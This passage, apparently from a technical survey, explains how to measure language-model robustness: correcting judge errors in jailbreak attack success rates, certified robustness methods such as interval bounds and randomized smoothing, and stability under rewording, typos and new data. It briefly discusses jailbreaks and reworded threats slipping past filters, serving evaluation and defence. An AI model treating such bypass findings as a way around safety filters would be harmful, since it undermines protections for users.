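This gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.5 for the first system and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5 for the second, which is the true rate for both. Testers can estimate the judge's error rates by having people label a sample of responses that the judge has also labelled, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains.

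They need a separate sample for each system. If they pool the two samples and use the average rates, 0.83 and 0.23, for both systems, the corrected results are 0.38 and 0.62, which are further apart than the uncorrected ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this kind of shared calibration. The correction divides by TPR − FPR, so it magnifies any error in the rates, especially when the judge can barely tell successes from failures.

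Some automatic judges do poorly on the responses that matter most, those counted as successful attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses to attacks, all of which one automatic judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 of them harmful, which is 22%, although the text prints 78%. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did little better than guessing. The sample left out obvious refusals, which judges usually get right, so this result applies to flagged responses but not to all responses.

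False positives also accumulate over repeated tries. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless responses as successes, and its mistakes are independent, 50 tries per request would produce a reported success rate of 39.5% even if no attack ever worked. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported rate, which used a very large number of tries, had the lowest rate after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision. This correction can only lower a rate, because it leaves out harmful responses that the judge missed. Using several judges doesn't reliably fix the problem, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. Having people read several of the flagged responses to each request helps more.

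### When to report a rate

*Comparison requires valid measurement* makes four recommendations for comparing attack success rates. Testers should define what they are measuring, including the goals, conditions and success criterion, and choose rates whose comparison would support the conclusion they want to draw. They should also check that complying with each request really would be a failure. Finally, they should report the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack, and correct for differences where necessary. This last step is the most expensive because it requires human labels for every combination of system and attack, and the paper found that jailbreak studies rarely do it. Testers who can't afford it can at least keep all the responses, so that others can apply a different judge or count the tries differently.

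The paper also accepts that attacks can be useful even when no success rate is measured. Much of this testing aims to discover failures that nobody had thought of, and one real example is enough for that. If a single reworded threat gets past filter B, its developers have something to fix, whether the attack success rate is 33% or 3%. But they can't tell from that example whether B is safer than A, or whether the next version of B is safer than this one. And if every attack they try fails, another might still succeed. Only a mathematical proof can rule that out, and only for the kinds of change the proof covers.

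## Proving a bound on robustness

In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) measured how much an attack can miss. They trained a small network, partly on attacked sentences, to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. An attacker could make up to three typos, each replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. The network labelled 79.0% of the clean sentences correctly, and 74.9% after an attack called HotFlip. When they tested every permitted combination of typos, only 25.8% of the sentences kept the right label in every version. One change that HotFlip missed in these experiments turned "seen" into "sern" in "you've seen them a million times", which switched the label from negative to positive.

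That sentence has 26 letters, and the test allowed one replacement for each. It has 26 versions with one typo, 325 with two and 2,600 with three, and a computer can easily run all 2,951. This soon becomes impossible as texts get longer. The film reviews used in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) had a median of $10^{31}$ permitted versions. A certificate is a proof, obtained without running every version, that the system's answer stays the same on all of them.

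### Carrying ranges through a network

Both teams used interval bound propagation, which replaces the numbers in a network's calculation with ranges. The network represents each word as a list of numbers. For each number, the method takes the lowest and highest values among the word and its permitted substitutes, then calculates the range of every result that depends on that number.

Most steps in a network multiply inputs by weights and add them up. If $z=b+\sum_j a_jx_j$ and each $x_j$ lies between $\ell_j$ and $u_j$, the lowest possible $z$ combines the lowest inputs where the weight is positive with the highest inputs where it is negative:

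$$z_{\min}=b+\sum_{a_j>0}a_j\ell_j+\sum_{a_j<0}a_ju_j$$

Swapping $\ell_j$ and $u_j$ gives the highest possible $z$.

Suppose a threat filter scores the message "I will hurt you" and flags it if the score is above 0.5. Each word has one number, and only "hurt" and "will" have substitutes. The number $h$ is 0.9 for "hurt", 0.8 for its substitute "harm" and 1.0 for its substitute "injure". The number $w$ is 0.4 for "will" and 0.2 for its substitute "shall". The filter calculates $a=h+w$ and $b=h-3w$, sets $b$ to 0 if it is negative, and gives the message a score of $a-b$.

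| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| $h$ | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| $w$ | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| $a=h+w$ | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| $h-3w$ | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| $b$, after setting negative values to 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Score, $a-b$ | 0.6 | 1.4 |

The score can't fall below 0.6, so the filter flags all six versions of the message. In a system with several labels, the lowest score for the right label must exceed the highest score for any other label.

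### Why bounds can be loose

If the threshold were 0.7, the method could not certify this message, because 0.6 is below the threshold. The filter would still catch every version, since the lowest score any of the six actually gets is 0.8. The calculation combined the lowest $a$, which requires "harm", with the highest $b$, which requires "injure", and no message has both words in the same place.

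The simplest case of this error is $x-x$, which is always 0. Interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent, so when $x$ lies between −1 and 1, it gives a minimum of $-1-1=-2$ and a maximum of $1-(-1)=2$.

Ranges also include combinations of numbers that match no word. If a word has the numbers (0, 1) and its only substitute has (1, 0), the ranges include (1, 1), so the certificate has to cover it too.

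Bound tightness measures how close the calculated range of scores is to the true range. In the example, the calculated scores span 0.8 and the true scores span 0.6. Tightness is useful only alongside accuracy, because a filter that gives all messages the same score has perfectly tight bounds but can't distinguish between them.

The bounds become looser as ranges pass through more layers. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds on BERT grew exponentially with depth and became too loose to use. Training can help tighten the bounds. Jia and colleagues trained their networks to reduce the worst loss that the bounds allowed, and let the training move the word representations so that similar words fitted into smaller ranges.

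They also considered the simpler remedy of giving similar words the same representation, so that no substitution could matter. But chains of similar words would have merged 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### Reading certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a system answers correctly and for which there is a proof that the answer stays correct under every permitted change. It can be too low, because loose bounds miss inputs that are really safe. Accuracy under attack can be too high, because attacks miss changes that work. For the same set of permitted changes, the true figure lies between them:

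$$\text{certified accuracy}\le\text{true robust accuracy}\le\text{accuracy under attack}$$

Jia and colleagues reported both limits for networks that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. These are the results for one type of network after three kinds of training:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
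| With randomly altered reviews added | – | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With interval bounds | 81% | 75.0% | 74.2% |

On the reviews tested, the true accuracy under attack of the network trained with interval bounds is between 74.2% and 75.0%, so a better attack could lower the measured accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points. For the network trained on randomly altered reviews, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%.

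A wide gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy may come from a weak attack or from loose bounds. Huang and colleagues' exhaustive checks show that the error in attack-based estimates can be large or small. With typos, the attack overestimated robustness by 49 points. With synonyms, which gave far fewer versions to search, a network trained in the same way scored 76.8% under attack and 74.6% in the exhaustive check. If that network's certified score had been much lower, the cause would have been loose bounds.

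This makes certified accuracy risky for comparing systems. In *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) tested two small language models that predicted from a written census record whether someone earned more than $50,000. They tried to prove that swapping gender words could not change the prediction. Both models were 88% accurate. They certified 90% of 50 sentences for the model with eight transformer blocks (the repeated units of a language model), but 12% for the one with ten. They could not tell whether the larger model was unfair or just harder to verify. An employer who chose the model with the higher certified share might therefore reject a fair one.

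Certified accuracy also has the same weakness as ordinary accuracy on unbalanced tests. Filter C never flags anything, so its answer never changes. Its certified accuracy is 95% on the 1,000 messages but zero on the 50 threats.

### Other ways to get a certificate

Interval methods require the altered text to be as long as the original, so they can't handle a missing or extra letter. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, avoid this by calculating the most that inserting, deleting or replacing one character can change the winning label's lead. If that limit is 1 and the lead is 2.5, two edits can't change the answer. In a test on sorting news articles by topic, their method certified 38.80% of the articles against one edit and 13.93% against two. It works on convolutional networks, an older and simpler design than today's language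 models.

Randomized smoothing needs only a system's outputs, so it works on models that are too large for interval methods or whose internal workings are secret. To apply it to a message filter, a service makes many copies of each message, hides random words in each copy and takes a majority vote of the filter's decisions. The robustness guarantee covers this voting system, not the filter on its own.

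Suppose the service hides each word with probability $\beta$ and a sender changes $d$ words. With probability $\beta^d$, a copy hides all the changed words, and the filter sees exactly what it would have seen in the original. In the worst case, the filter gets every other copy wrong. If it flags a share $p$ of the copies of the original message, the share $p'$ for the altered message therefore satisfies

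$$p'\ge p-(1-\beta^d).$$

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) derive this formula in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*. With $\beta=0.8$ and $p=0.95$, two changed words leave at least 0.95 − 0.36 = 0.59 of the votes, still a majority. With three changed words, the lower bound falls to 0.46, so the guarantee covers at most two. If the service hid half the words instead, it couldn't guarantee the result against even one change. Hiding more words extends the guarantee but leaves less text for the filter to classify. At $\beta=0.8$, 41% of the copies of a four-word message would be completely blank, so the example is realistic only for longer texts.

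The service has to estimate $p$ from a sample. If the filter flags 960 of 1,000 copies, the service can be 95% confident that $p$ is at least about 0.95. The guarantee is therefore statistical, with up to a 5% chance for each message that an unlucky sample produces a false certificate.

### Certificates for large language models

Two 2025 papers applied smoothing to well-known language models. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* covers models that detect harmful requests. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) covers sentiment, news topics and school maths. The last column gives the average number of changes the certificate covered.

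| Model | Task | Permitted change | Changes covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Detecting harmful requests | Replacing any tokens | 2.02 |
| Llama 3 8B | Detecting harmful requests | Replacing tokens in an added suffix | 6.41 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | Sentiment of film reviews | Replacing words | 1.58 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | Topic of news articles | Replacing words | 3.51 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | School maths problems | Replacing words | 1.16 |

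For the film reviews, the standard deviation was as large as the average, so the share of reviews certified for one change, for two, and so on would be more useful than the average.

The ChatGPT-3.5 figures are also weaker guarantees than they seem. A language model first shortens each text to its most important words, and the certificate covers only changes to the shortened version. The size of the guarantee depends on a factor between 0 and 1 that represents how stable the answers are when synonyms replace the hidden words. A lower factor gives a larger guarantee, but if the factor is too low, the guarantee is false.

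Methods that calculate exact bounds inside the network still handle only small models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends them to models the size of BERT-tiny and GPT-2. Its certificates cover findings about how parts of a model behave, not the accuracy of the model's answers.

Some certificates depend on assumptions that only testing can support. SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, makes copies of a prompt with random characters changed and combines the model's responses. Its original guarantee assumed that a jailbreak always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this is rarely true, because success rates fall gradually, and replaced it with an assumption about the probability of failure. The paper used two known kinds of attack to estimate how success rates fall. A new attack that still works after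 more characters have changed could violate the assumption, so the certificate still partly depends on which attacks were tested, which is the problem certificates are meant to solve.

"Certificate" can also mean a guarantee about an average. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) calculates limits on how often AI agents choose a suitable software tool when the available tools vary in a specified way. When the researchers added useless tools with labels such as "official", the certified upper limit on this rate was 0.20. This is strong evidence of a weakness, but it concerns the agent's success rate over many draws of tools and gives no assurance about the worst draw.

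### Why the metric has narrow uses, and what it offers within them

A proof of robustness requires specifying the permitted changes first. A certificate that covers swaps among "hurt", "harm" and "injure" doesn't cover "hvrt" or a complete paraphrase. The set of permitted changes also can't be too broad. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that if any character can replace any other, the ranges at the start of the network include every text of the same length, so no useful certificate is possible.

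A certificate also requires a definition of the right answer. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), which concerns tampering with training data, explains why certification methods designed for labels are poorly suited to generated text. Changing one word of a reply affects the probabilities of all the later words, and a certificate that requires identical wording would count a harmless rewording as a failure. A judge could instead label each reply safe or unsafe, but the guarantee would then depend on the judge being right.

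Computation is another obstacle, though the amount needed depends on the method. Jia and colleagues calculated interval certificates for 1,000 reviews in 5 seconds, while the attack took more than three hours. Smoothing takes much more computation for large models. With 1,000 copies per message, a service that handles a million messages a day would need a billion model calls a day. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, report that smoothing typically takes tens of thousands of runs per input. They reduced the computation by nearly a factor of ten on images.

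Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that using certificates after testing carries risks. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, but in daily use nobody knows the correct answer in advance. If a sender has already reworded a threat so that the filter calls it harmless, that wrong answer may still receive a certificate. Certificates can also help attackers by showing them where not to search, so a service should keep certificates private.

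*Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that, for small changes to inputs, certification ends the cycle of new defences and new attacks. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction will hold if the attacker stays within the certified limits. No attack test can give that assurance. If the filter catches a threat and has an exact certificate for it, no permitted substitution will get that threat through, however many the sender tries.

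A proven bound is valuable when the service's operators can list the changes that matter, such as swapping gender words in a salary prediction or replacing letters with similar-looking symbols. If the list is short enough, they should test every version of the input instead, which gives the same assurance as a certificate and avoids loose bounds.

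## Measuring stability under rewording, noise and new data

People who use a language system word the same request in different ways, make typing mistakes and write about things the test didn't cover, though most aren't trying to fool the system. Testers measure how well it handles this variation by comparing its answers before and after a change to the input that shouldn't affect the correct answers.

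### What a rewording does to the answers

Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions and gets 70 right. Testers then reword every question without changing its meaning and ask again:

| Before and after rewording | Questions |
|---|---|
| Right both times | 55 |
| Right, then wrong | 15 |
| Wrong, then right | 10 |
| Wrong both times, with different answers | 5 |
| Wrong both times, with the same answer | 15 |

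Accuracy falls from 70% to 65%, so the absolute drop is 5 points. The relative drop divides this loss by the clean score. If $C$ is the clean score and $P$ the score after the change, it is

$$\frac{C-P}{C}=\frac{70-65}{70}\approx 7.1\%.$$

The flip rate is the share of inputs whose answer changes, whether or not it was right. For $n$ inputs $x$ with altered versions $x'$, it is

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\mathbf{1}[f(x)\neq f(x')].$$

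The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the answers differ and 0 when they match. Here 15 + 10 + 5 = 30 answers change, so the flip rate is 30%. The drop is much smaller because the 10 gains cancel most of the 15 losses. These changes may not matter to a company that only wants the overall share of favourable reviews, but they matter a good deal when two patients ask the same medical question in different words and get different advice.

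A 5-point drop on 100 questions may also be chance. Twenty-five answers moved between right and wrong. If each move was equally likely to go either way, the difference between losses and gains would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{25}=5$, the same size as the drop. Some of the 30 answers might also have changed if the test had been repeated with the same wording. But wording can have its own effect, as *When Stability Fails* (2026) found with prompts that each gave stable results when repeated.

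*SecJev* (2026), a paper on models that make security decisions, reports how four sizes of model responded to paraphrased questions. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by less than one point for all four sizes, and at least 95% of answers stayed the same. But on a task about manipulated vehicle data, the 9-billion-parameter model changed its answer to 23% of the questions while its accuracy changed by one point.

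Some papers define "flip" more narrowly. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) counts only changes between right and wrong, which would make the rate in the example 25%. It compares language models with their compressed versions and finds that accuracy often differs by 2% or less while 5% or more of the answers flip.

Zhao and Yang (2026) use the broader definition in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*. They asked four small models 300 health questions each, then repeated the questions, each preceded by a false health claim labelled as unsupported. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano both changed about 19.5% of their answers, but Qwen's accuracy fell by 6 percentage points and GPT's by 8. Zhao and Yang conclude that GPT abandoned more right answers, while Qwen more often swapped one wrong answer for another. That doesn't follow from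 these figures, because Qwen's accuracy would also fall less if it corrected more of its wrong answers. Both drops are probably real, but the gap between the models is 6 questions out of 300, which could easily be chance.

An average over tasks can hide large differences between them. Qwen's average loss of 6 points came almost entirely from one task, judging whether tweets favoured vaccines, where it lost 19 points. It lost 1 point on questions about medical research and gained 2 on questions from medical exams. Replacing medical terms with everyday words lowered the four models' scores by 1.4 points on average, compared with 7.2 for the false claims.

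Testers can measure the flip rate even when nobody knows the right answers. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used a language model to label work tasks as exposed or not exposed to automation. Three rewordings of the instructions changed between 11% and 16% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 tasks. These percentages show how much the results depend on the wording, but not which wording gives better labels.

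### Stable answers can be wrong

Filter C, which never flags a message, has a flip rate of 0% under any rewording. So does a model that answers "A" to every multiple-choice question. Testers can catch that model by reordering the options and recording the option it picks rather than the letter. "A" then stands for a different option each time, so every answer counts as a flip. Reordering wouldn't catch a model that always picks the longest option.

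*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) studies how reordering answer options affects 41 open models on 12 benchmarks. Each option appears in each position once, and a question counts as flipping if the model chooses a different option in any of the orders. The paper shows that the difference in accuracy between any two of these orders can't exceed the flip rate, because a question that never flips is either right in all of them or wrong in all of them. A low flip rate therefore guarantees that accuracy is stable across these orders, but accuracy may still be low.

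Accuracy also limits the flip rate. A question that flips must have at least one wrong answer, since the model picks two different options and only one can be right. With $K$ options, and $A$ as the average accuracy over the $K$ orders, this gives

$$\text{flip rate}\le K(1-A).$$

A model that averages 95% on four-option questions can flip on at most 20% of them, which explains part of the advantage that accurate models have on this metric. This limit isn't the whole explanation, because Ok and colleagues found that flip rates closely tracked accuracy, falling as it rose, even where the limit had no effect.

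They also examined a method for making answers less dependent on order, which multiplies each option's probability in one order by its probability in the reverse order and picks the option with the largest product. The method removed about a third of the flips and raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. But the share of questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points. A developer who looked only at the flip rate would miss that many of the newly stable answers were wrong.

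### Relative drops and weak models

A model that scores 12% can't lose 20 points, so absolute drops make weak models look robust. For this reason Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, use the relative drop. They tested ten models as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. The tasks came from APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law, and Toolathlon, which covers the use of software applications. The researchers removed information, added irrelevant information or introduced errors in one of four places: the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier context or the tool descriptions. Here are the scores of five of the models:

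| Model | APEX-Agents, clean | APEX-Agents, altered | Relative drop | Toolathlon, clean | Toolathlon, altered | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 | 29.7 | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 | 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 | 8.3 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 | 7.1 | 40.8% |
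| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 | 23.0 | 28.1% |

Hunyuan and Qwen had the same clean score on APEX-Agents, but Qwen's score fell almost three times as much under perturbation. Someone choosing between them on the clean score alone would have missed this difference.

Kimi-K3 had the smallest relative drop of the ten models on APEX-Agents, but its score of 39.0 on altered tasks ranked eighth. DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost nearly half its score and still scored higher than Kimi-K3 on the altered tasks. As with attack success rates, a buyer should look at the score on altered inputs rather than the relative drop.

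On Toolathlon, Hunyuan had the larger relative drop of the two models that tied on APEX-Agents. That reversal is weak evidence, because each benchmark contributed only 25 tasks and Hunyuan's clean score of 16.0 means it solved four. If it had solved three, its clean score would have been 12.0 and its relative drop 31% instead of 48%. When the clean score is low, one lucky success can change the relative drop a lot.

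Which test looks harder can also depend on whether drops are measured in absolute or relative terms. The ten models lost an average of 15.3 points on APEX-Agents and 6.6 on Toolathlon, but the relative drops were 21.8% and 26.4%.

Relative drops can also make weak models look more robust than they are when some answers can be guessed correctly. On four-option questions, guessing gives 25% on average. Suppose a weak model falls from 40% to 35% and a strong one from 80% to 70%. Both have a relative drop of 12.5%, but the weak model fell from 15 points above guessing to 10, a loss of a third, while the strong one fell from 55 to 45, a loss of 18%. A model that only guesses has no drop at all. Subtracting the guessing score from $C$ in the denominator corrects for this, as long as the model does clearly better than guessing on the clean test.

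Some of the changes in *AgentPerturb* go beyond rewording. When a user's request lacks a necessary figure, the agent has to ask for it, so a failure shows that the agent didn't obtain the missing information. On Toolathlon, this kind of omission hurt performance far more than any other change. Success rates also leave out the extra tokens an agent uses to recover. When the inputs were altered, Hunyuan's successful runs used 73% more tokens on average because a few runs became very long, while the median hardly changed.

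### Combining scores from many wordings

A model may handle one rewording well and another badly, so testers often try several. They then have to decide how to combine the scores. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, argue that the answer depends on who will use the result. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks, with about 6.5 million test instances in all. For most of the tasks they had well over 100 wordings of the instruction, which a language model had written and people had checked. They propose three scores, where $s_i$ is the model's score with wording $i$ and $k$ is the number of wordings:

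| Score | Formula | Intended user |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | $\max_i s_i$ | Someone building a product around one fixed instruction |
| Average | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_i s_i$ | A model's developer, reporting how it copes with different wordings |
| Combined | $\text{maximum}\times\bigl(1-(\text{maximum}-\text{average})\bigr)$ | Someone choosing one model for many applications |

On a rhyming task, the open model Falcon had a maximum of 0.74, tied for the best, but an average of only 0.17. Its combined score is 0.74 × 0.43, or 0.32, while a model with a maximum of 0.50 and an average of 0.45 would get 0.48. Falcon is still the better choice for a company that can find its best instruction and keep using it, but a company whose customers write their own instructions should prefer the other model.

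The maximum is partly luck, because it is the best of many scores. Suppose 200 wordings all have a true accuracy of 50%, and testers try each one on a separate set of 100 questions. The best will score about 64% on average. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise developers to check the chosen wording on new examples.

The combined score can fall when the maximum rises. With an average of 0.17, raising the maximum from 0.60 to 0.74 lowers the combined score from 0.34 to 0.32. This can happen when a developer discovers one much better instruction among hundreds, because the average barely moves. The score then falls even though the model has become more useful to anyone who can choose the instruction. Reporting the maximum and the average separately avoids this.

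The operators of a service open to the public may care most about the worst case, which can be measured in two ways. In the example with 100 questions, the worse of the two wordings scores 65%, but the model answers only 55% of the questions correctly under both wordings. The second figure is better for operators who need every user to get a right answer. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) found that the worst wordings were mostly specific to each model and almost impossible to predict without testing the model, so testers can't just find the worst wording for one model and reuse it for others.

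The range is the best score minus the worst. Like the worst case, it depends on how many wordings the testers try. If scores across wordings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, the expected range is about 3.4 points for 3 wordings, 6.5 for 12 and 10 for 100. The standard deviation stays around 2, so it is easier to compare between studies.

As with attacks, testers should state the size of the change. In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) put typing errors into 10%, 30% and 50% of the words in each question. Users' real messages are the best guide to which level to test.

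### How much wording matters for current models

Mizrahi and colleagues tested mostly small open models that are now several years old. Falcon's score on one task fell from 0.81 to 0.19 when they changed "include" to "have" in the instruction. These results raise the questions of whether such large changes come from the models or from the scoring, and whether newer models still show them.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) think that much of the apparent sensitivity to rewording comes from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 wordings each. The usual method for scoring multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities a model gives the listed options, and can miss a right answer in an unexpected format. Under that method, the accuracy of the open model Gemma-2 on a set of science questions ranged from 0.25 to 0.90, with a standard deviation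 of 0.28. When a language model instead compared each response with the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. The ranking of the four open models also became much more consistent across wordings.

On maths problems, results were about as stable when a program that recognised equivalent expressions replaced the language model as judge. This makes it less likely that the model was too lenient to notice differences. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) still gives some reason for caution, since judges' preferences can depend on how their prompts are worded. Given two equivalent prompts, one judge kept the same preference on only 8 of 10 questions, and another on 7. But that test was tiny, and choosing the better of two responses is harder than checking a response against a known answer.

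Strict matching may explain some of the variation that Mizrahi and colleagues found, because they required an exact match on two of their three benchmarks. The Falcon example comes from the third, which had its own scoring program.

Average scores can stay stable across rewordings while individual answers change. Hua and colleagues had people check the responses to 300 questions, 50 from each benchmark. For 73% of the questions, the response was right under all 12 wordings or wrong under all 12. The other 27% were right with some wordings and wrong with others, and this share rose to 48% on a set of difficult science questions. The researchers take the 73% figure as evidence that wording has little effect. They make a good case that average scores and rankings are steadier than people had thought, but a weaker case that individual answers are.

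Newer models still lose accuracy when typos damage the question. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each kind of change, they took the loss from the clean score to the worst version. These are the average losses for four of the eight models, in percentage points:

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word changes | Stray symbols around the prompt | Added text, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
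|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing did little harm except to GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the paraphrases may have been easy because a language model wrote them, in more uniform language than people use. Llama's large loss from stray symbols might partly be a scoring problem of the kind Hua and colleagues describe, if the symbols changed how it wrote its answers. The losses are also somewhat inflated because they are based on the worst of several scores, which is partly low by chance, and the researchers ran each test only once.

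The paper reports that a single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, counting even a swap of two neighbouring models. For the mildest changes, the rank correlation between the clean and altered results was about 0.9, close to the 0.89 produced by two separate swaps of neighbours among six models. A leaderboard may therefore still separate strong models from weak ones even when its exact order means little. Stray quotation marks and line breaks were more disruptive, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.67 when the prompt contained no worked examples.

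*Brittlebench* also reports how much of the variation in right and wrong answers comes from the wording. If $p_i$ is the share of versions of question $i$ that the model gets right, and $\bar p$ is its average over all questions, the brittleness score for one benchmark is

$$\frac{\text{average of }p_i(1-p_i)}{\bar p(1-\bar p)}.$$

In the example with 100 questions, 25 are right under one wording and wrong under the other, so each has $p_i(1-p_i)=0.25$. The average over all 100 questions is 0.0625, the denominator is 0.675 × 0.325, or 0.219, and the score is 28%. A much better model that gets 97 questions right under both wordings, one wrong under both and two right under only one has almost the same score, 26%, although wording affects only 2% of its answers. The paper's finding that wording accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in the commercial models' results could therefore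 be true even if very few answers changed.

The scores of some recent models barely change with the instructions. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. One instruction simply asked for the answer, another prescribed a detailed method, and the third allowed only a letter in reply. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%. A statistical test showed that the differences for both models were smaller than 2 points. Two small models, which scored between 57% and 63%, also had no significant differences, but their results were too uncertain to rule out differences of 2 points or more.

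The two studies' results for GPT-5 can be reconciled, since Ku let the model reason at length and changed only the instruction, while Romanou and colleagues restricted its reasoning and altered the questions. A model that gets nearly 99% right also has little room to vary. Reasoning may not help much against typos, however. When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step, its average loss from three kinds of word changes fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

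Someone writing a fixed instruction for a current leading model can therefore worry less about its exact phrasing than the 2024 results suggest. Systems that rely on a small model, or whose users type carelessly, should still be tested with realistic mistakes.

### New data and effective robustness

A threat filter built on forum posts may have to read teenagers' text messages. The messages aren't reworded forum posts, so there are no pairs of inputs to compare and the flip rate doesn't apply. Testers can still calculate how much the filter's score drops from a test on forum posts to one on text messages. But better models usually do better on both tests, so it's hard to tell whether a training method has improved robustness specifically or the model in general.

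Effective robustness is the score on new data beyond what the score on the original data predicts:

$$\text{effective robustness}=P-\beta(C)$$

Here $C$ is the score on the original kind of data, $P$ is the score on the new kind, and $\beta(C)$ is the new-data score that comparison models with the same $C$ typically get. Suppose that filters with 80% accuracy on forum posts usually get 70% on text messages, and those with 90% on forum posts usually get 84%. A filter that scores 80% on forum posts and 75% on text messages has an effective robustness of +5 points, and one that scores 90% and 82% has −2 points. The second filter is still better for text messages, by 82% to 75%, so this metric is more useful to a researcher studying training methods than to a buyer.

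In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to more than 350 models. Their original data was SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and their new data was 15 other question sets, including some about news stories and product reviews. They got $\beta$ by fitting a trend to models trained fully on SQuAD.

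Most models followed the trend closely. Neither larger size nor methods designed to make models more robust gave a noticeable improvement over it. Models that answered without training on SQuAD, or after seeing only a few examples in the prompt, did better than the trend predicted. But the best fully trained model scored about as well on the new data as the best model that used examples in the prompt, and more than 10 points better on SQuAD. Its effective robustness was lower only because its SQuAD score was higher.

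Training can also remove effective robustness. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) found that models pre-trained on larger datasets had effective robustness partway through fine-tuning but lost it by the end. A single measurement after training would not have shown this loss.

These studies predate today's chatbots, and the metric is harder to apply now. It needs a clear distinction between original and new data, but developers train current models on huge collections of text whose contents are often secret. A set of product reviews that was new to a model trained on SQuAD may be in a chatbot's training data. The trend also depends on which models the researchers include, so values based on different groups of models aren't comparable.

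### The worst group

Even when the data come from a single source, an average can hide a group of inputs that the system handles badly. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group with the lowest score:

$$\min_{g}\ \frac{\text{right answers in group }g}{\text{inputs in group }g}$$

Suppose that 10 of the 50 threats in the test of filter B contain slang. B catches 38 of the 40 ordinary threats and 7 of the 10 with slang. Its overall recall is 90%, but its recall on the worst group is 70%. If young people use slang in most of their messages, the filter protects them less well than its overall recall suggests.

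*Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) tested whether models could identify which social group a toxic text was aimed at. For one small Llama model, accuracy differed by 42% between texts about Black people and texts about white people. About 40% of the test set was machine-written, and accuracy was 20% higher on that part than on the text written by people. If the 20% means percentage points, overall accuracy was about 8 points higher than accuracy on the text written by people.

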